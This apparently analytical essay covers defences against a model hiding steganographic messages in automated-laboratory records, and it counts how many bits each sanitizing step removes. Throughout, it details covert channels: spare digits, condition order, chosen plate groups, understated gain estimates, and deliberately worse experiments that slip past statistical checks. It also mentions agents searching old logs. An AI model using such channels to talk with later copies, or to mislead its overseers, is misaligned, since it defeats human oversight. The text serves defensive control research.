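The main criticism is of a test for hidden reasoning that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6. The test trains one copy of an earlier model on the original reasoning and another on a paraphrased version. Equal performance is meant to be evidence that the model's ability didn't depend on a hidden code, but the copies would also perform equally well if the code survived the paraphrasing. If the second copy does worse, the paraphraser may have damaged useful reasoning. A laboratory that rewrites its records to look for hidden state has the same problem. It could plant a known code and measure how much of it the rewriting removes.

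Another approach is to train a paraphraser to expose hidden content instead of deleting it, as Anwar and colleagues did with the code words in the coin-flip task. They rewarded the paraphraser for reducing the steganographic gap and penalised it when the model's own answer changed. It nearly eliminated the gap, mainly by making the text more useful to a reader who didn't know the code. This would suit a laboratory that wants to keep a useful plan but put it in plain words. But to train such a paraphraser, the staff would first need a question that the hidden information helps to answer.

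### What a paraphraser can reach in a laboratory record

In the enzyme campaign, paraphrasing applies to the justifications and notes. If 3 bits per kilobyte survive rewording, a justification would keep a little over 1 of its 10 bits. The rest of the proposal could still hold about 427 bits, so even a perfect paraphraser would remove only about 2 per cent of the proposal's capacity.

A concentration of 2.437 can't be paraphrased. Changing it to 2.5 before the plate is run changes the experiment, and changing it afterwards makes the record false. Similarly, if the model proposed variants of the enzyme, altering one letter of an amino-acid sequence would specify a different protein. Some of these fields could be standardised, but that requires rules about which details matter, not rewording.

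Hidden information in the choice of experiment is harder still to remove. Roger and Greenblatt discuss choices that a weak paraphraser can't safely replace, such as which example to give or which large prime number to use in a cryptographic program. The paraphraser may recognise that the choice could carry information but be unable to produce another that works as well. In other cases it doesn't know what it can safely change, such as whether two steps of a program can be swapped. Likewise, a weak model rewriting a plate design might not know whether the third decimal of a concentration matters, and it might not be able to design an equally informative plate.

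Measurements in the notes need protection too. Changing "0.8 units per minute" to "0.8 units per second" would introduce a sixtyfold error that a later instance might take as evidence. The laboratory could have ordinary software copy values and units unchanged and let the paraphraser reword only the surrounding text, but any information hidden in the choice of those values would then survive.

Targeted paraphrasing can also remove useful information. Removing every warning from the notes would destroy a code based on warnings, but it would delete a remark that the detector had started to drift, which the next instance needs to interpret the readings.

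It may also matter when the developer introduces the paraphraser. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that paraphrasing cut the accuracy of an established hidden channel between two agents from 98.8 to 45 per cent. But three pairs that communicated through the paraphraser from the start still reached 75 to 87.5 per cent. Those agents kept their histories and learned from feedback, which a memoryless model can't do between rounds. But training on whole simulated campaigns could have a similar effect, because if the paraphraser is already in place, training can reward codes that survive it. A developer who adds the paraphraser only after training avoids that pressure, though content-based codes could still have developed for other reasons.

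## How can records and proposals be sanitized, and at what cost?

Sanitizing can remove nearly all of the roughly 440 bits that one proposal in the enzyme campaign could hide, because most of them would be in details that ordinary software can set. It can't stop the model from influencing which experiments the laboratory runs. Sanitizing should do little harm to the science if the laboratory removes only what the model wrote and keeps everything its instruments and staff recorded, but published tests measure that harm only indirectly.

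### Minimal requisite fidelity

The underlying principle comes from network security. An active warden is a program that alters messages in transit instead of just watching for suspicious ones. *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* (Fisk, Fisk and colleagues, 2003) describes one built for a firewall and introduces the idea of minimal requisite fidelity, a level of detail that is acceptable to a signal's legitimate users but too low for hidden messages to survive. The warden passes on only that much detail, so it doesn't need to know whether a hidden message is present. Los Alamos National Laboratory, whose researchers developed such wardens, contrasts them with systems that respond only after detecting an attack, when the attack may already have done substantial damage.

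How much hidden information a warden can remove depends on the format. No specification defines which details of a photograph matter, so a warden can only add noise up to the point where people would object. Internet packets follow strict rules that random noise would break, but the warden can use the same rules to identify which variations mean nothing. For example, it can set to zero any bits the protocol leaves unused. Fisk and colleagues concluded that a warden can completely eliminate certain hidden channels in structured formats like packets.

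A laboratory record contains both structured data and the model's prose. Concentrations, wells and units have definite meanings, and a list of 12 conditions describes the same experiment in any order, so software can always sort the list without losing information. The model's prose is not specified this precisely, so the laboratory can either reword it, which leaves hidden content largely intact, or do without it.

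### Recounting the bits

The laboratory should sanitize each proposal before it runs the plate. If software rounds a concentration from 2.437 to 2.4 before the robot dispenses it, the record is accurate. Rounding the entry afterwards makes the record slightly wrong, because the robot dispensed 2.437.

Fixed fields can replace the justification. Software can work out from the designs which factor each plate varies and over what range, then fill in the fields. This removes the 10 bits in the text. If the form instead asks the model to pick one of four reasons for the plate, that choice can carry up to 2 bits.

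A form that only rejects invalid entries isn't enough to sanitize a proposal, because the choice among equivalent valid entries can still carry information. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes a laboratory that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran for six months. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, and software checked each design against rules on plate layout, controls, replicates and permitted volumes. These checks were meant to catch errors, and only two of the 480 plates turned out to have fundamental flaws. But different valid files can describe the same plate. Each file can list the plate's 78 mixtures in any order, and that order alone can hold 382 bits. A sanitizer therefore also has to convert all equivalent versions of a design into one, for example by sorting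 the mixtures.

Rounding removes the 80 bits in the spare digits. The rounding steps should be no finer than the dispenser can deliver or the readings can distinguish. Sorting the conditions then removes 29 bits. The sorting has to happen before the conditions are assigned to wells, because software that put the first condition in the first column would otherwise carry the original order into the layout.

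Assigning the wells by software removes 315 bits, or 72 per cent of the total. The record can still show where each replicate was, so a later instance can check whether wells at the edge dried out. Those positions carry no message because the model didn't choose them. The laboratory must also choose the seed, the number from which software generates its random choices, because whoever picks the seed can use it as a message. *Steganography Without Modification* (2026) describes how a receiver can recover the seed from text that a language model generated with it.

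Finally, the model can submit all eight near-tied plates and let software draw one at random.

| Measure | Bits removed | Bits left | Cost to the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 437 | None |
| Software fills in fixed fields | 10 | 427 | The model's explanations and suggestions |
| Rounding | 80 | 347 | Little, if the steps match the equipment's precision |
| Sorting | 29 | 318 | None |
| Software assigns the wells | 315 | 3 | Staff must specify what makes a layout good |
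| Random draw among near-tied plates | 3 | 0 | A slightly less informative plate on average |

The last 3 bits in each proposal are a small share of the total, but they add up to 57 bits over the 19 proposals that a later instance can read. That is enough to encode four of the 14-bit numbers that identify a plate layout.

A model might adapt to these rules. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) points out that the two ends of a hidden network channel can work out which rules a fixed warden applies and adjust to them. It proposes that the warden periodically switch to a new random subset of its rules. In the laboratory, a model could learn most of the rules without testing them, just by reading six plates of sorted, rounded conditions. But knowing that software sorts the list doesn't help a model hide anything in the list's order. Switching rules makes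 sense for a measure that removes only part of a message, such as paraphrasing, but it would be a mistake for sorting, because the order would carry information whenever sorting was off.

### Leaving the AI out of the query

Bengio and colleagues would leave any reference to the AI out of the question, so that a hidden agent can't use it to learn about its own situation. In the enzyme record, "the conditions you proposed in round 6" would become "plate 6". If a query has to mention the AI, it can include the assumption that the AI is sandboxed or otherwise cut off from its environment. For experiments, they would treat the AI's computations as outside the hypothetical world and exclude any tampering from the experiment's scope.

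This wording removes none of the 437 bits, because the digits and wells stay the same. It might make a later instance less likely to look for a message from itself. The effect would be stronger if ordinary software designed some of the plates. If three of six unlabelled plates came from the model, a later instance would have 20 possible sets of three to decode. In a campaign where the model designs every plate, a later instance can assume that it designed them all.

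Leaving out who chose the plates is safer than denying that an AI chose them. If the training data showed that an AI had, a query that contradicted this could assume something impossible and so have no single correct answer.

### Checking that a proposal follows from its seed

A model run twice with the same weights, query and seed should produce nearly the same text. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use this to limit what an attacker can hide. They assume the attacker controls the server that runs the model and wants to smuggle out its weights inside ordinary answers. A trusted system logs every input, output and seed. A separate server reruns a random sample and flags tokens that the model was unlikely to have produced with that seed.

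The match is never perfect, because computers round numbers differently depending on their hardware and workload, so the attacker can still hide information in that small variation. On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the method reduced the information an attacker could extract to less than 0.5 per cent. At 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

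A laboratory with 20 proposals per campaign could check all of them. This would expose anyone who altered a proposal, or who reran the model with different seeds and kept the output they wanted. Without these checks, choosing among eight outputs would provide another 3 bits.

But Rinberg and colleagues say that their scheme doesn't protect against a model that reveals its weights as intended behaviour. A model that writes codes into its own proposals is a similar case. Once the seed is fixed, the proposal depends only on the record and the weights, but the weights may encode a rule such as "use order A when temperatures are rising". The code would then pass the check, which would correctly confirm that the model produced order A.

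Sampling several proposals has the same limit. Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026), in *Prior or Feedback?*, had a language model choose settings for fine-tuning a neural network that simulates physical systems. For each trial, they sampled three proposals and ran the one closest to the other two. They point out that this reduces the influence of one unusual sample but can't correct a bias that all three share. A code in the model's weights would be a shared bias, so this method wouldn't correct it.

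### What the choice of experiment can still convey

The random draw removes all the information in the choice only if the list includes every near-tied plate. Suppose *N* plates are about equally informative, the model nominates *k* of them, and software draws one. The model could divide the *N* plates into *N*/*k* groups and nominate the group that stands for its message. The draw hides which plate in the group the model would have preferred, but the plate still reveals the group. The choice can therefore convey up to

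log₂ N − log₂ k = log₂(N/k) bits.

This is zero with eight near-tied plates and eight nominations. With 64 near-tied plates and eight nominations, it is 3 bits, the same as with eight plates and no draw.

There may be far more than 64 near-tied plates. If each of the 12 concentrations could move one step up or down without a noticeable loss, there would be 3¹², or 531,441, such plates. The choice among them could encode 19 bits, and a draw from eight nominations would still leave 16. It would be better to have the model name a range for each concentration and software draw the exact value within it. The model could then send a message only through its choice of ranges.

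Ordinary software could also compile the list by estimating the information gain of many candidate plates. If the software relies on the model for those estimates, the model can still shape the list. For example, the model could understate the value of four of the eight plates so that only the other four qualify, which would convey one bit. An independent estimate would expose this, and the enzyme campaign is simple enough to allow one. But a laboratory may be using a language model because nobody has good software for ranking its experiments.

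Once the laboratory handles near ties itself, the model has to propose worse experiments to send more information. Suppose the best plate has an expected gain of 2.0 bits and another has 1.6. If the model signals by choosing each half the time, it sends one bit per plate, and the laboratory loses an average of 0.2 bits of expected gain per plate. A 14-bit number would take 14 plates, and the laboratory would lose 2.8 bits in total, more than it expects to learn from its best plate.

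The model loses less information gain per hidden bit if it picks the worse plate less often. If it does so one time in ten, it conveys 0.47 hidden bits per plate and loses an average of 0.04 bits of gain, or about 0.09 per hidden bit instead of 0.2. But the 14-bit number would then take about 30 plates, and the campaign has only 20.

The staff can look for the loss by comparing each plate with the best candidate on the independent list. If the estimates are off by about 0.1 bits per plate at random, the average over 20 plates has a standard error of 0.022 bits. An average loss of 0.2 bits would be unmistakable, but a loss of 0.04 bits would be less than two standard errors. An honest model that sometimes misjudges plates would also produce a loss, so this comparison can't prove that the model is signalling. The laboratory could reject any plate that falls short of the best candidate by more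 than a set amount, but it would then need an exception for calibration plates.

### What automated laboratories keep in their records

Network defences against covert channels generally slow down legitimate traffic. Xing, Kang and Chen write in *NetWarden* that every earlier defence reduced performance. A laboratory that runs one plate a day wouldn't notice the time that sorting and rounding take, but they could remove information that the next proposal needs.

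*Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) compares methods that combine language models with Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model of past results to choose the next experiment. Some methods give the language model the full history every round, while others give it plain-language summaries or the output of software tools.

In the first three of the GPT-5 laboratory's six steps, GPT-5 received a file of protein yields. From the fourth step on, the staff also gave it raw fluorescence readings, control results, reagent lot numbers, dispensing errors, the quality of each plate's calibration, instrument settings and actual incubation times. Costs fell and yields rose sharply. But the staff had also given GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and a paper describing the best previous recipe, and they had improved the DNA and the cell extract, so the experiment can't show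 how much the fuller records helped.

The added records came from instruments and laboratory systems, not from GPT-5, so a sanitizer that removes only model-written material would keep them all. A laboratory should therefore decide what to delete based on who or what wrote it. Even a long, detailed plate reader log is safer to return to the model than a three-word remark the model wrote.

GPT-5's own notebook entries were useful too, largely because people read them. Early entries recorded variation of more than 40 per cent between replicates on the same plate. After the staff adjusted the stock solutions, the median variation was 17 per cent. GPT-5 also suggested so many new reagents that the staff asked it to rank them, then added those they could buy to the list it could use. Several were used in the best recipes. This is a documented case of reingestion in a real laboratory, although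 nothing suggests that the notes held a hidden message.

A sanitized version of the same process would still have people read the notes, decide which reagents to buy and add the reagents' names to a fixed list. Deleting the notes would have lost the ideas in them.

The same laboratory provides some evidence on random draws. In the first three steps, another language model acting as a senior scientist scored the designs. In the next two, the staff picked at random among designs that passed the software checks, and results still improved. The best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs. Choosing at random didn't obviously hurt, but the staff were drawing among complete plates that GPT-5 had written, so a message that GPT-5 repeated in every candidate would have been in whichever plate they drew.

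Albert is a simpler system that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency built to explore virtual laboratories. Rowstron and Chadha (2026) explain in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* that it keeps a raw log of recent tool calls, observations and reasoning. When the log approaches the model's context limit, one of Albert's agents compresses older entries into a knowledge base. This lets a run continue for many cycles without resending its whole history. Rowstron and Chadha list information lost in summarising as one possible cause of Albert's failures.

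Summaries like these are a poor way to sanitize a record. They may destroy some hidden encodings, as in the memory tests by Mukhopadhyay and Nair, but a model that writes the summary gets new choices about what to mention and how to say it. If the enzyme record becomes too long, ordinary software can replace each set of eight readings with its average and spread. That gives the model no choices, though averaging could hide a pattern among the individual readings.

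### Tests with altered or missing records

If a model ignores part of its record, deleting that part doesn't affect its performance. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested whether a model used its past results. Their system chose 128 genes to switch off in each of five rounds, looking for those with a strong effect on a cell. In one version, they randomly reassigned past results among the genes. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, the system found an average of 53 genes with a strong effect when given the true results and 54 when given the shuffled ones, across five data sets.

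The results did contain useful information. On one data set, the system found 39 genes with a small Llama model, while a standard statistical method that used the same model's numerical representations of the genes found 148. At least one of two such methods beat the Llama system on four of the five data sets. The language models were relying on prior knowledge about genes.

Chan and Mora Jimenez found different behavior in a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With its weights frozen, the model had 20 trials to find good settings. It beat random search in all 36 comparisons and a standard optimizer in 35. When they swapped past scores among the settings it had already tried, its next proposal changed, relative to a control, by about as much as replacing one of its 12 settings. The effect was positive in all 18 runs. They didn't test whether responding to the scores improved the final result, but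 it would now be risky to assume that a model can do without them.

In the control, rewriting every score in scientific notation, so that 0.0129 became 1.29e-2, had a median effect of zero on the next proposal. Putting numbers into a standard format therefore seems to have little effect on proposals, at least for this model. More drastic changes may have a larger effect. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) concludes that how well language models use feedback depends on how it is represented, so a laboratory would need to test its own format.

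Two other experiments altered higher-level notes but left the measurements available. *FGSS-BO* (2026) describes a system in which a language model manages hypotheses during optimization. In six pairs of runs on a cell-biology task, one run in each pair built its hypotheses from shuffled results, while its statistical model still received the true ones. The final score averaged 0.028 higher with true feedback, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.023 to 0.085. Early progress was slightly faster with shuffled feedback, but the interval for that difference also included zero. Six pairs are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from accurate notes.

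In the other experiment, Rowstron and Chadha had Albert search for a good alloy by adjusting 40 ingredients. Some versions could pass general advice from one run to the next, such as "validate noisy hits". A sanitizer blocked exact ingredient values so that later runs couldn't copy earlier answers. Over 50 runs for each model and version, the more elaborate versions of Albert showed surprisingly little automatic benefit, but advice seemed to change how some models worked. For example, GPT-5.4 averaged about 35 experiments per run when it could write code and about 22.5 when it also had the advice.

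That sanitizer removed numbers that would have given away the answer but let through free text, where a model could hide a message in its choice of advice. A defence against hidden messages should do the reverse. The result therefore suggests that losing such advice may do little harm, but it doesn't show how well a record with measurements and no prose would work.

These tests removed different things, so their results can't simply be added together. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) similarly warn against treating conversation context, memory of past episodes, task records and learned skills as interchangeable.

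A laboratory could also use the simulated campaigns that test for hidden state to measure how much sanitizing reduces its performance. If campaigns with sanitized records did worse, the sanitizer might have removed either scientific evidence or hidden memory. If performance recovered once software supplied the missing facts in labelled fields, the laboratory could keep supplying them openly.

It could also move some of the work to ordinary software. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) proposes a laboratory in which the optimizer is a shared, persistent component outside the language model. The optimizer could use every reading at full precision, while the language model received a shorter, standardized view.

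### Failed experiments and the full archive

A failed experiment is hard to interpret without an explanation. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says that an AI scientist should work out whether a failure contradicts the hypothesis or comes from the procedure, a reagent, an instrument or the analysis. In the GPT-5 laboratory, a unit-conversion error left every well on one plate with only glucose and ribose, so the plate made no protein. If the record had listed the intended mixtures beside their zero yields, a later instance of the model could have concluded that all 78 mixtures were useless.

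Staff or instruments can record most such causes with a fixed set of codes, such as "wrong contents", "dispensing error" or "detector drift". Unusual failures need free text, which staff can write themselves as long as they don't copy the model's wording. The difficult case is a failure that only the model has explained. Its diagnosis might be the most useful sentence in the record, but the model could also hide something in it. Staff would have to confirm the diagnosis and restate it, which takes time and may lose details they don't understand.

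The reduced view also leaves out too much for another laboratory to reproduce the work, so the laboratory should keep a full archive for people and auditors. The archive should hold the original proposals, justifications, layouts, software versions and seeds, as well as every random draw and the plates that weren't selected. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that an AI agent can try many tests and report only the one that succeeded, and that typical systems don't record the comparisons the agent discarded. Without a record of the draws, outsiders couldn't tell whether the laboratory had drawn once or had kept drawing until it got the plate it wanted.

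The archive is also necessary for detecting hidden messages, because sorting and rounding erase the patterns that would show whether the model had been writing codes. If the staff keep the original proposals, they can still run the rewriting test on them.

The model must not have access to the archive. In early runs of Albert, some agents that could see old logs or shared folders searched them for previous attempts instead of rediscovering the rules by experiment. Rowstron and Chadha consider this a sensible response to available evidence rather than cheating, and they sandboxed later runs. A laboratory whose model can open files would need the same separation, because one readable copy of the archive would restore all 437 bits per proposal.
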